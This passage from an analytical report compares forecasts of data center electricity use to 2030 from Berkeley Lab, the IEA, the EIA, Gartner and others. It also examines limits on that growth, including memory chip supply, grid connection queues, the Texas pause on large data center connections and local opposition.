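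Differences in assumed utilization probably narrow the gap between the IEA's estimate and Berkeley Lab's. The IEA also takes its utilization rates from the 2024 report, which assumed 40% for inference. At that rate, an inference server averages 40% of its rated power, a third more than it would at the 20% utilization Smith and colleagues now assume. If the IEA kept the older assumption, each of its inference servers would use more electricity for the same rated power, and the difference in installed equipment would be larger than the difference in electricity use suggests.

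That difference is large for AI alone. Berkeley Lab projects that AI servers in the United States will use 357 TWh in 2030, or about 406 TWh including efficient cooling. The IEA projects about 465 TWh for AI-focused data centers worldwide. The categories do not match exactly, but the two estimates are unlikely to both be right unless almost all AI computing is in the United States or much of it takes place outside AI-focused facilities.

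Measured by new equipment, Berkeley Lab's estimate for the US is also about as large as the IEA's for the world. AI servers that use 357 TWh a year draw an average of 41 GW. If that is 36% of their rated power, their combined rated power is 113 GW. Nearly all of them enter service in the five years to 2030, so the US adds an average of about 23 GW a year, or 16 GW measured by what the servers draw when busy. The IEA expects operators worldwide to be adding about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030.

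Part of the gap could come from how the IEA divides equipment among countries. It starts with IDC's regional breakdown and adjusts it using each economy's level of digitalization, data center revenues and lists of projects. Berkeley Lab uses IDC's figures for the United States directly, including a generous allocation of custom AI chips.

The IEA's allowance for bottlenecks may also lower its figure. Berkeley Lab's estimate partly accounts for supply limits, because IDC's chip forecasts allow for limited manufacturing capacity. But it does not reduce the number of servers to reflect delays in connecting data centers to the grid. If chips are delivered faster than data centers can be built and powered, the IEA's lower figure could prove more accurate even if IDC's sales forecasts are right.

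### Comparison with the EIA

The EIA's figures cover only servers, so they are comparable only to the server portion of Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh total. AI servers account for 55% of that total and 84% of server electricity, so all servers account for 55 ÷ 84 = 65% of the total, or about 425 TWh. Multiplying a server-only figure by 649 ÷ 425 = 1.53 gives an estimate for whole data centers.

The table applies this conversion to the EIA's 2030 figures, which are themselves estimates. The IEA's server figure is based on the assumption that storage and networking use 10% of its US total.

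| United States in 2030 (TWh) | Servers | Whole data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 425 | 649 |
| IEA Base Case | about 300 | 426 |
| EIA, if server use doubles from 2025 to 2030 | about 210 | about 320 |
| EIA High Electricity Demand case, steady growth to 2050 | about 160 | about 245 |
| EIA Counterfactual Baseline, steady growth to 2050 | about 140 | about 215 |

Berkeley Lab's estimate is two to three times the EIA's on a like-for-like basis. Its estimate of 425 TWh for servers in 2030 is close to the 446 TWh that the EIA projects for 2050 in its baseline. Berkeley Lab also estimates that there will be nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, similar to the roughly 18 million in the EIA's baseline for 2050.

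The EIA's starting point is also lower. According to Smith and colleagues, cooling and other overhead used 31% of US data center electricity in 2024, and networking used 4.5%. If storage used about 5%, servers used about 60%. At the same share, servers would have used 140 of the 234 TWh in 2025, compared with the EIA's estimate of about 105 TWh. This 35 TWh difference is small compared with the 2030 gap of at least 215 TWh.

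The EIA's estimate is probably lower than Berkeley Lab's because of how the EIA extends the growth in servers to 2050. A model with a 25-year horizon can reach a plausible long-run total but miss a surge in the first five years, although the EIA's own figures for 2030 may be higher than the steady-growth estimates in the table. The EIA uses Berkeley Lab's older 2024 report, but this does not explain the gap, because Berkeley Lab's current estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range it gave in 2024.

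### Berkeley Lab's figure in the IEA's world total

A simple calculation, which neither organization has published, shows how much the US estimate matters for the world. It replaces the IEA's US figure with Berkeley Lab's and keeps the IEA's figures for every other country:

945 − 426 + 649 = 1,168 TWh

Replacing the IEA's US figure with Berkeley Lab's adds 223 TWh to the IEA's global projection, bringing it close to Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh. If Gartner's forecast is exactly 1,200 TWh, it exceeds the IEA's by 255 TWh, and the added 223 TWh is equal to 87% of that difference. By comparison, the IEA's Lift-Off Case adds only 63 TWh to its Base Case for the whole world.

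Both IEA figures in the calculation come from Spencer and Singh. Using the rounded world total of 950 TWh and the US figure of about 430 TWh from the 2025 report gives 1,169 TWh, so mixing the two editions makes almost no difference. If the IEA has since raised its world figure to about 1,000 TWh, the result would be between 1,168 TWh (if all of the increase is in the United States) and 1,223 TWh (if none of it is).

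The uncertainty in Berkeley Lab's estimate has a larger effect on the world total. Its low figure of 521 TWh would give a total of 1,040 TWh, which is still above the Lift-Off Case, and its high figure of 843 TWh would give 1,362 TWh.

A known weakness is the treatment of custom AI chips. IDC uses the same shipment total for the United States as for the world, and Smith and colleagues do the same because they have no data on how many chips go elsewhere. Some certainly do, since Google sells computing time on its TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The IEA's figures for other countries may already include these chips, in which case the calculation counts them twice.

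The High ASIC scenario indicates how large this error could be. Adding 15% more custom chips raises US consumption by 15 TWh, so custom chips account for roughly 100 TWh in total. If half of them were abroad, the US figure would fall by about 50 TWh and the world total would be about 1,120 TWh. Double counting could therefore explain some of the extra 223 TWh, but less than half even if all the chips were abroad.

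The same problem could affect GPUs, because the calculation assumes that the additional equipment in the United States is also additional for the world. If the IEA and Berkeley Lab expect manufacturers to produce the same number of GPUs but disagree about where they will be installed, a higher US figure should mean lower figures elsewhere, and the world total would stay much closer to 945 TWh. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Berkeley Lab's US figure for AI electricity use would leave only about 60 TWh of the IEA's AI total for all other countries.

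Gartner may not agree with Berkeley Lab about the United States, despite the similar total. Tom's Hardware reported a US figure of about 204 TWh for 2026 alongside Gartner's forecast, while Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply about 302 TWh. If the 204 TWh figure is Gartner's, its forecast for the rest of the world in 2026 is about 361 TWh. The equivalent IEA figure is about 299 TWh, calculated by subtracting its interpolated US figure of 255 TWh from its interpolated world total. Gartner's forecast would then be higher than the IEA's outside the United States and lower within it.

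## What do other analysts project?

Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh in 2030 is toward the high end of recent worldwide estimates. Goldman Sachs's growth forecast in *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) implies a higher total of about 1,320 TWh. BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research firm, appears to expect about 1,110 TWh. According to Stenlund's *Ny prognos* (2026), the IEA's November projection is around 1,000 TWh a year by the end of the decade. For the United States, most other analysts' estimates are closer to Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh than to the IEA's 426 TWh.

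### Worldwide estimates

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast twice. In December it expected data center electricity use to grow by 175% between 2023 and 2030, up from an earlier forecast of 165% (Goldman Sachs, 2025). By March 2026 it expected 220%. The investment news site Longport puts the increase at 905 TWh, with 60% of it in the United States. If 905 TWh is 220% of the 2023 figure, data centers used about 411 TWh in 2023 and would use 1,316 TWh in 2030. The trading platform Webull reports a 2030 total of 1,350 TWh, but with an increase of 905 TWh, that total would mean growth of only 203%.

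Goldman's 2030 figure is higher than Gartner's, but its growth rate is lower, at about 18% a year from 2023 compared with at least 20.8% a year from 2024 for Gartner. Goldman starts from a higher level, with 411 TWh for 2023 compared with Gartner's 387 TWh for 2024.

BloombergNEF's press release says data centers will use 1,114 TWh of electricity "by 2050", up from 500 TWh in 2025, but the 1,114 TWh figure is probably for 2030. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* repeats the 2050 date. The release also says that 1,114 TWh would be 3.6% of world electricity demand. Since 500 TWh was 1.9% of demand in 2025, total demand that year was about 26,300 TWh. BloombergNEF expects total demand to grow by 29% by 2035 and 69% by 2050, so 1,114 TWh would be about 3.6% of demand in 2030 or 2031, but only 2.5% in 2050. Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF ups BESS forecast as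 renewables add resilience* reports that data center use triples by 2035 in the same outlook, which would already be about 1,500 TWh.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers will use 2,354 TWh in 2035. If use rises to that level from 500 TWh in 2025, it would reach 1,085 TWh in 2030 with the same percentage growth each year, or 1,427 TWh with the same increase in TWh each year. Gartner's forecast for 2030 is between those two figures.

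Other worldwide estimates are harder to compare. The research firm GlobalData expects consumption to triple by 2030, according to Power Technology's *Global data centre power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData* (2026). That would be 1,160 TWh starting from Gartner's 2024 figure, or 1,455 TWh starting from the IEA's 2025 figure. *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, by the property services firm JLL, projects growth of 14% a year, the same as the IEA's Base Case. Capacity would rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). At the IEA's load factor of 48%, 200 GW would use about 840 TWh a year if that capacity includes cooling equipment. If it covers only computing equipment, the total with cooling would be about 1,180 TWh, based on the IEA's 2025 ratio of total electricity use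 to computing capacity.

Schneider Electric (2024), an electrical equipment maker, published four scenarios for AI's electricity use, excluding other computing. In the highest, AI uses 880 TWh in 2030, according to Techzine's *Schneider Electric warns of AI's impact on energy use*.

### Estimates for the United States

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) projects that US data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. In its medium scenario, they use 13% of US electricity, which would be roughly 575 TWh. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of installed capacity. The consulting firm McKinsey has scenarios of 81, 96 and 114 GW.

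451 Research, part of S&P Global (2026), gives the highest figure in gigawatts. It expects grid power demand of 183.2 GW, up from 117.1 GW in its June 2025 forecast. Its low-end case for all of North America has data centers using 755 TWh in 2030 (Grama, 2025). Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts US demand through 2027.

The table lists these estimates in the units their publishers used.

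| Publisher | Date | Territory | Base-year figure | 2030 figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2026 | World | 2023 (about 411 TWh implied) | 220% increase | AI and other data centers |
| BloombergNEF | May 2026 | World | 500 TWh (2025) | 1,114 TWh (probable year) | Data centers |
| GlobalData, in Power Technology | June 2026 | World | – | Threefold increase | Data centers |
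| JLL | 2026 | World | 103 GW | 200 GW | Capacity |
| Schneider Electric | December 2024 | World | 100 TWh (2025) | Up to 880 TWh | AI only |
| EPRI | February 2026 | US | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh | Data centers and cryptocurrency mining |
| McKinsey | Early 2026 | US | 34 GW (2025) | 81–114 GW | Data center demand |
| S&P Global | May 2026 | US | 64.4 GW (2025) | 183.2 GW | Grid power, with cooling and cryptocurrency mining |
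| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US | 31 GW (2025) | 66 GW (in 2027) | Data center demand |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | – | 118 GW | Installed capacity |
| Grama | November 2025 | North America | 386 TWh (2025) | 755 TWh | Low-end case, with cryptocurrency mining |

The gigawatt figures differ much more than the electricity use behind them. EPRI's slides give 45 GW and 380 TWh a year for the low scenario, and 94 GW and 790 TWh for the high one. In both scenarios, average demand works out to about 96% of the gigawatt figure, so EPRI's gigawatt figures are close to average demand. The 64.4 GW from 451 Research cannot be average demand. An average that high would mean 564 TWh of electricity use in 2025, more than twice Berkeley Lab's estimate, and cryptocurrency mining is unlikely to account for all of the difference.

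BloombergNEF's worldwide figures for 2025, 84 GW and 500 TWh, imply a load factor of 68%, compared with 48% for the IEA and 49% for Gartner. BloombergNEF probably counts only the capacity of computing equipment but includes cooling in the electricity use. The IEA's figures of 485 TWh and 82 GW of computing equipment also give a load factor of 68%.

At a 68% load factor, the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects in the United States in 2030 would use about 700 TWh. The vendor blog post Introl's *BloombergNEF Raises Data Center Power Forecast 36% to 106 GW* gives figures from the December 2025 edition that imply a load factor of only 46%, which would reduce the total to about 480 TWh. But 46% doesn't fit the July forecast, in which data centers reach 194 GW and about 20% of US electricity in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. If the rest of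 the country uses as much electricity as it does now, a 20% share would be about 990 TWh, and the load factor would be 58%. BloombergNEF's 2030 figure therefore more likely corresponds to 600 to 700 TWh.

Two other forecasts give similar results. Goldman's worldwide forecast puts the US share of the increase at about 543 TWh. US data centers used 168 TWh in 2023, calculated from Berkeley Lab's growth rate, so their total would be about 710 TWh. McKinsey attributes about 70% of growth in US electricity demand to data centers. That share is apparently about 450 TWh between 2025 and 2030, which would bring their total to about 680 TWh. The IEA's 426 TWh is near the bottom of EPRI's range.

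### Forecasts from construction pipelines

Goldman's US forecast starts from lists of planned data centers:

1. The analysts take project schedules from the data company Aterio, which tracks individual sites through permits, official announcements and satellite images.
2. They assume that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time, falling to about 50% over the next two years.
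3. After these reductions, operators add 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, compared with 8.5 GW in 2025. Capacity rises from about 45 GW at the end of 2025 to 95 GW at the end of 2027.
4. The analysts assume that data centers draw 70% of their capacity, which gives 66 GW.

If every project opened on time, capacity would reach about 139 GW and demand 97 GW, so the second step removes almost a third of the demand. About 72% of data centers scheduled to open within four quarters have opened on time. Averaging the capacity at the start and end of 2027, and again taking demand as 70% of capacity, gives about 470 TWh for the year, a level Berkeley Lab does not expect US data centers to reach until 2028.

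Pipelines overstate growth when the same project appears more than once or never goes ahead. Goldman's analysts point out that developers often apply for power in several regions and build only at the best site. According to BloombergNEF, an Ohio utility's pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility required large customers to make financial commitments. British data center projects have requested 100 GW of grid connections, and an official at the energy regulator Ofgem told City AM that some will not be able to connect.

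Inexperienced developers add to the risk. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. The median project among the 100 is 8.7 times the size of the largest one its developer has completed, up from 2.1 times in early 2015.

EPRI accounts for this uncertainty by varying the share of projects that developers complete. All three scenarios include most or all projects under construction. The low scenario adds 25% of projects in advanced planning. The medium scenario adds 75% of projects in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning, and the high scenario raises these shares to 100% and 30%. The 410 TWh difference between the low and high scenarios therefore comes mainly from assumptions about unbuilt projects and how quickly new buildings fill up. EPRI warns against treating announced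 capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

Forecasts based on project pipelines can also be too low for later years, because developers have not yet announced everything they will build. BloombergNEF's US forecast for 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) attributes the first increase mainly to new early-stage projects, and BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for the second was another 101 GW of announcements. The forecasts closely follow developers' plans and would presumably fall if developers withdrew those plans.

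Projections that cover only the largest companies can miss growth elsewhere. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), an academic study, projects that leading AI companies' data centers will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030, up from about 118 TWh in 2024. This growth of 13% to 17% a year is similar to the IEA's rate for all data centers. However, BloombergNEF expects the US capacity of the four largest cloud and internet companies to triple over the next decade, and that of all other companies to nearly quintuple.

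### Forecasts from chip sales

BloombergNEF compares its US pipeline forecast with a scenario based on AI chip sales, as forecast by its sister research group, Bloomberg Intelligence. It calculates that the chips would require 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), reports that rapid AI adoption would add 1,935 TWh of demand by 2033. This appears to be the same scenario, since 325 GW at a load factor of 68% would use about 1,935 TWh a year.

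The chips would require 63 GW more US capacity by 2033 than BloombergNEF expects developers to build. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints and says it could close if customers bought fewer chips, installed more of them abroad or replaced old ones sooner, or if developers built faster than ever before. The scenario covers only AI servers, so the full gap is larger.

Forecasts based on chip sales tend to be too high when data center construction lags behind chip manufacturing, and they depend on sales well beyond existing orders. Goldman's worldwide forecast has a similar weakness. According to Longport, the bank raised it partly because its technology analysts expected more AI server shipments and partly because operators were choosing more powerful servers to answer users' requests.

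### Energy-system models and scenarios

BloombergNEF's May outlook models the whole energy system, as the EIA's does, and meets total electricity demand with the technologies that are cheapest over time. Analysts can't update such a large model every time a developer announces a new campus. The May outlook implied about 1,500 TWh for data centers worldwide in 2035, and by November BloombergNEF expected 2,354 TWh. Roughly 60% of the increase came from a July revision that added 88 GW to the US forecast for 2035, equivalent to about 520 TWh at a load factor of 68%. When growth is accelerating, forecasts from energy-system models are likely to be too low, as the EIA's may be for 2030.

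Schneider describes its scenarios as "not predictions". They come from a system dynamics model, which represents feedback between quantities that affect one another. In Abundance Without Boundaries, more efficient AI encourages so much more use that its electricity consumption rises from 100 TWh in 2025 to 880 TWh in 2030 and 1,370 TWh in 2035. In Energy Crisis, AI competes with the rest of the economy for electricity, and its consumption peaks at 670 TWh in 2029 before falling to 190 TWh in 2035. In Limits to Growth, shortages of power and chips keep AI's consumption to 510 TWh in 2030 and 570 TWh in 2035 (Smartgridsinfo, 2025). Small changes in the assumed feedback can lead to very different outcomes, so the method is better suited to exploring risks than to estimating a likely total.

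### Does Gartner exceed Schneider's highest scenario?

Gartner's 1,200 TWh covers all data centers, while the 880 TWh in Schneider's most aggressive scenario covers only AI. It is therefore misleading to say, as some press coverage has, that Gartner's figure exceeds Schneider's.

Under the earlier assumptions about AI's share of Gartner's total, AI would use 810 to 920 TWh in 2030 including supporting equipment, about the same as in Schneider's highest scenario. AI servers alone would use 530 to 600 TWh, well below that scenario. Schneider's starting point of 100 TWh in 2025 is close to Gartner's 95 TWh for servers alone, which suggests that the server-only figures may be the better comparison. From those starting points, AI consumption grows about sixfold by 2030 in Gartner's forecast and almost ninefold in Schneider's scenario.

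Schneider Electric's later regional studies also include some very high cases. For the United States, Schneider projects that AI could use up to 500 TWh in 2030, compared with the 357 TWh that Berkeley Lab projects for AI servers. Its European study, *Charting A Sustainable Path for AI Needs a Europe-Wide Approach* (2025), gives a range of 45 to 145 TWh, the top of which exceeds the 114 TWh the IEA projects for all European data centers.

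### Shared data and commercial interests

The US estimates of 600 to 710 TWh from Berkeley Lab, Goldman, BloombergNEF and McKinsey are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Berkeley Lab takes its shipment figures from IDC, as the IEA does. Goldman and BloombergNEF can draw on chip forecasts from their own colleagues, but those analysts study the same few manufacturers and many of the same customers' spending plans. EPRI, Goldman and BloombergNEF also all rely on developers' announcements for their pipeline forecasts.

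Forecasts therefore tend to move together. EPRI's latest projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because developers announced or started many projects in the meantime. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 US forecast by 52% in seven months, and 451 Research raised its own by 56% in less than a year. If developers cancel many projects, all of these forecasts could be too high.

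Agreement between forecasts is stronger evidence when they use different methods. EPRI notes that its pipeline projections are broadly consistent with Berkeley Lab's 2024 estimates, which start from equipment shipments. But the top of EPRI's range is more than twice the bottom, so many other estimates would also be consistent with it.

Several publishers also do business with the industry they forecast. JLL serves data center developers and investors, Gartner sells research to technology suppliers, and Goldman's clients invest in many of the companies involved. Schneider has a data center division and sells electrical equipment, so it could benefit from expectations of rapid growth and from concern about the grid. Bloomberg's *Looming US Power Crunch to Impair AI Abilities, Schneider Says* (2025) reports the company's warning that the United States could face a shortfall of up to 175 GW of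 generating capacity by 2033.

These interests justify checking the assumptions behind high forecasts, but they do not explain the gap between Gartner and the IEA. JLL's growth rate matches the IEA's. Berkeley Lab's US estimate is more than 50% higher than the IEA's, although the lab is government-funded and has no equipment or property to sell.

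## Can chip supply and power grids support 1,200 TWh by 2030?

Gartner expects data centers to use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, but it also warns that grid supply will be "insufficient to meet the demands of future data center construction." If the forecast doesn't account for that shortage, actual consumption will be lower.

Gartner's wording suggests that its forecast refers to actual electricity use rather than demand that might go unmet. Gartner calls the figure "electricity consumption" and presents it as a continuation of its figure for 2025, a year that had already ended. Its analyst Linglan Wang says that power availability already constrains AI capacity, so Gartner knew about the shortage when it published the forecast. Even with a grid shortage, data centers could generate their own electricity. However, Gartner describes no adjustment for shortages in its announcement and attributes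 the rise in gigawatts to growing demand.

If Gartner is forecasting actual use, its forecast depends on manufacturers supplying enough chips and utilities supplying enough power. Manufacturers can probably make enough memory chips to meet Gartner's figures through 2027. Reaching 1,200 TWh in 2030 would probably require more memory than they can make now, and new grid connections at nearly twice the pace the IEA expects.

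### The required pace

Gartner's forecast rises from 565 TWh in 2026 to at least 1,200 TWh in 2030. The average load that data centers add each year is:

(1,200 − 565) ÷ 4 ÷ 8.76 = 18.1 GW

For the IEA's Base Case between 2025 and 2030, the same calculation gives:

(945 − 485) ÷ 5 ÷ 8.76 = 10.5 GW

Measured from 2025, growth in Gartner's forecast averages 17.2 GW a year. It rises from about 13 GW in 2026 to 16 GW in 2027, then averages 19 GW a year after that.

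Utilities have to plan for more than the average load. Gartner's power figure rises by 158 GW between 2026 and 2030, or about 40 GW a year, compared with 22 GW a year of installed capacity in the Base Case.

Data centers are unlikely to cause a worldwide electricity shortage. The increase in demand that Gartner forecasts would account for only around 15% of the growth in world electricity consumption, if consumption kept growing at the pace the IEA forecasts through 2027. The difficulty is supplying large amounts of power at particular sites within a few years.

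### Memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which passes data to the processor very quickly. By early 2026 it had become the main limit on production of AI servers. Spencer and Singh report analysts' estimates that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. If that is the servers' rated power, three adjustments convert it into average load:

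1. Servers draw less than their rated power on average. Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030 imply 36% for AI servers, while the IEA's figures imply 49% for all computing equipment. At those rates, 25 GW of servers draws 9 to 12 GW.
2. Cooling, storage and networking add to the load. In Gartner's forecast for 2027, data centers use 1.53 times as much electricity as their servers, which brings the total to between 14 and 19 GW.
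3. Some new servers replace old ones. If AI servers last five years, few will retire before 2028, because sales took off only in 2023. By 2030, however, every AI server that was running in 2025 will need a replacement.

Gartner's increases of 13 GW in 2026 and 16 GW in 2027 therefore fit within the memory limit, although 2027 is tight if servers average only 36% of their rated power.

For 2030, it is easier to count all the servers in operation. If servers last five years, these will be the ones that manufacturers ship from 2026 to 2030. The table shows the average shipments needed if AI-optimized servers use 530 to 600 TWh of Gartner's total, as estimated earlier.

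| AI server electricity use in 2030 | Shipments needed if servers average 36% of rated power | Shipments needed if they average 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 530 TWh | 34 GW a year | 25 GW a year |
| 600 TWh | 38 GW a year | 28 GW a year |

Manufacturers could nearly meet Gartner's forecast at the current limit at 49%, but not at 36%. If they shipped 25 GW in both 2026 and 2027, they would have to ship 39 to 47 GW a year from 2028 to 2030. Operators could reduce the shipments needed by keeping servers longer. If every AI server from 2025 were still running in 2030, the reduction would be 16% to 18%.

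Memory production can grow only slowly because a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The memory in each leading AI system is also growing, from less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes up three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory.

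The conflict in the Middle East is a further risk to chip production. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants. Since then, manufacturers have relied on inventories and other suppliers.

### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage data centers can use, take two to three years to arrive on average, according to Spencer and Singh. Gas turbines can take around five years, and orders for them rose 70% in 2025. In many places, developers wait five to ten years for a grid connection.

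With those lead times, a developer who orders a transformer in December 2026 would receive it between late 2028 and late 2029, in time to affect consumption in 2030. A gas turbine would arrive around the end of 2031, and a new grid connection in a place with long queues would take at least that long. Most of the additional load in 2030 must therefore come from projects already in a queue or with equipment on order, or from places where connections are faster.

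The global pipeline of projects at the start of 2026 may not have been large enough for Gartner's forecast. Spencer and Singh calculate that completing all of it would at least double installed capacity. That is roughly what the Base Case requires, but Gartner's power figure grows to 2.8 times its 2025 level by 2030. Developers have announced many more projects since January, but the newest are the least likely to be operating by then.

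### The Texas queue

Texas shows how little of a project pipeline may be close to operation. Connection requests to ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had passed 230 GW by January 2026. By August they had roughly doubled to about 474 GW, with data centers accounting for around 90%, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

The record demand usually quoted for comparison is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023 (ERCOT, *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, 2026). Texas set a new record in July 2026, but it was still less than half of the 200 GW requested by projects facing a state audit (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026).

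Data centers in the queue to connect to the Texas grid would consume about 1,870 TWh a year if they used half of the capacity they have requested, the share Smith and colleagues assume for existing data centers. That is over 50% more than Gartner forecasts for data centers worldwide in 2030.

ERCOT's figures for April 2026, as reported by Data Center Frontier, divide the requests by stage. They cover projects planned through 2033.

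| Stage | Requests (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved but not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

The 25 GW in the "requirements met" and "approved" stages would use about 110 TWh a year at 50% of capacity. That is about a sixth of the increase in world data center consumption that Gartner expects between 2026 and 2030, which is a large contribution for one state but a tiny fraction of what the whole queue would use.

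The utility AEP Texas has contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88% of it for data centers. It cautions that the timing depends on whether resources are available.

ERCOT introduced its Batch Zero process in 2026 to identify the more credible projects. It studies qualifying requests of 75 megawatts (MW) or more together, instead of one at a time, to work out how much load each part of the grid can support. Developers must show that they control their site and have made financial commitments, among other conditions. They must also submit a technical model of how their facility will behave on the grid. Only about 18% of the first 290 models ERCOT reviewed were initially acceptable, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026).

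### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the Texas grid. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study and stopped giving data centers of 75 MW or more final approval to switch on. Seventeen large data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years, had completed every other step. Facilities below 75 MW could still connect.

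In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects. The agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the projects' effects on communities (The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

The pause on connecting large data centers still appears to be in force in early December. ERCOT said in August that the pause would last until the audit was complete. It plans to report its findings on December 10, and state regulators are due to discuss them on December 17. The Batch Zero study is due by April 9, 2027, but in August ERCOT did not yet know how the audit would affect the study's timing.

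The pause could also return in a different form. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections for residents. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that the moratorium would apply to new permits, so projects that already have permits might be able to continue.

A delay of a few months would have little effect on world consumption in 2030. Even at full size, the 17 facilities would use only about 29 TWh a year if they averaged half of their peak demand. A long moratorium would have a larger effect. BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Berkeley Lab estimates that US consumption will rise by about 347 TWh between 2026 and 2030. If 20% of that increase did not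 happen by 2030, consumption would be lower by about 70 TWh, which is 6% of Gartner's world forecast. Developers could make up some of the loss by building elsewhere.

Despite the pause, the EIA still forecast in September that the region that includes Texas would contribute more than any other to growth in US electricity sales through 2027.

The pause makes older evidence about construction schedules less reliable. In May, Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of US data centers opened on time. The share has probably fallen in Texas, where even finished facilities have had to wait for approval since August.

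### Local opposition

Opposition to data centers extends beyond Texas. Voters in ten states decided 41 data center measures in November 2026, and Bickerton reports that they supported restrictions or bans in the vast majority. In Virginia, the only state with more operating data centers than Texas, Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

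In an August University of Texas poll of registered voters, 57% opposed having a data center built in their community and 30% supported it. Residents' concerns include electricity bills, water use and pollution from gas generators. A faster grid connection would not address most of these concerns, and on-site gas generation could make the pollution worse.

Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At their figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for advanced AI data centers, those projects would total roughly 2 to 2.5 GW. This is small compared with the growth Gartner forecasts, but the count covers only three months in one country and predates the statewide pause in Texas.

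### Ways around the grid

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. Spencer and Singh calculate that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, because generators break down and AI computing causes rapid swings in demand. If their estimate of 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030 refers to generating capacity, it would support about 9 to 21 GW of demand. Gartner forecasts that average load will grow by 72 GW between 2026 and 2030, so on-site gas could supply at most 29% of the increase.

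The actual share may be lower. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the US projects with on-site gas have started clearing land or building. Their developers also face the same turbine shortage as utilities.

Flexible connections could add capacity sooner, because the grid has spare capacity for most of the year and a new data center mainly causes problems when demand is high. ERCOT has created a way for large users to connect if they agree to use less power when local lines are overloaded. The loss of computing can be small, since a data center that normally draws a constant 100 MW and halves its use for 200 hours a year loses only about 1% of its annual electricity. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and Spencer and Singh expect data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

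Flexible connections use existing lines and power plants more fully, so they could do more than on-site gas to bring consumption close to Gartner's forecast. But data center operators, who promise nearly continuous service, would have to accept interruptions.

### Investment and AI agents

Recent construction supports Gartner's expectation of fast near-term growth. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in about 18 months, equivalent to more than doubling every year. Gartner expects electricity use by AI-optimized servers to grow by 84% in 2026. The satellite figures cover only one group of facilities, which started from a small base, so the growth rate for all AI servers is probably lower.

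Companies are also spending enough to keep building quickly for now. The largest have announced $715 billion of spending for 2026, which will use almost all the cash their operations generate. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, and further increases in spending will require more borrowing.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could increase demand for computing. Spencer and Singh report that such uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. However, energy per task is falling by at least 90% a year. If an agent's task takes 1,000 times as much energy as a text query today, two years of improvement at 90% a year would reduce it to 10 times the energy of today's query. A user who moved from text queries to agents would still use more electricity than before.

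User growth adds to this effect. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Until 2028, however, stronger demand may raise the price of computing more than it raises electricity use, because manufacturers cannot quickly produce more memory. Stronger demand could also lead operators to run existing servers harder, which would increase electricity use without new chips or grid connections.

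## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

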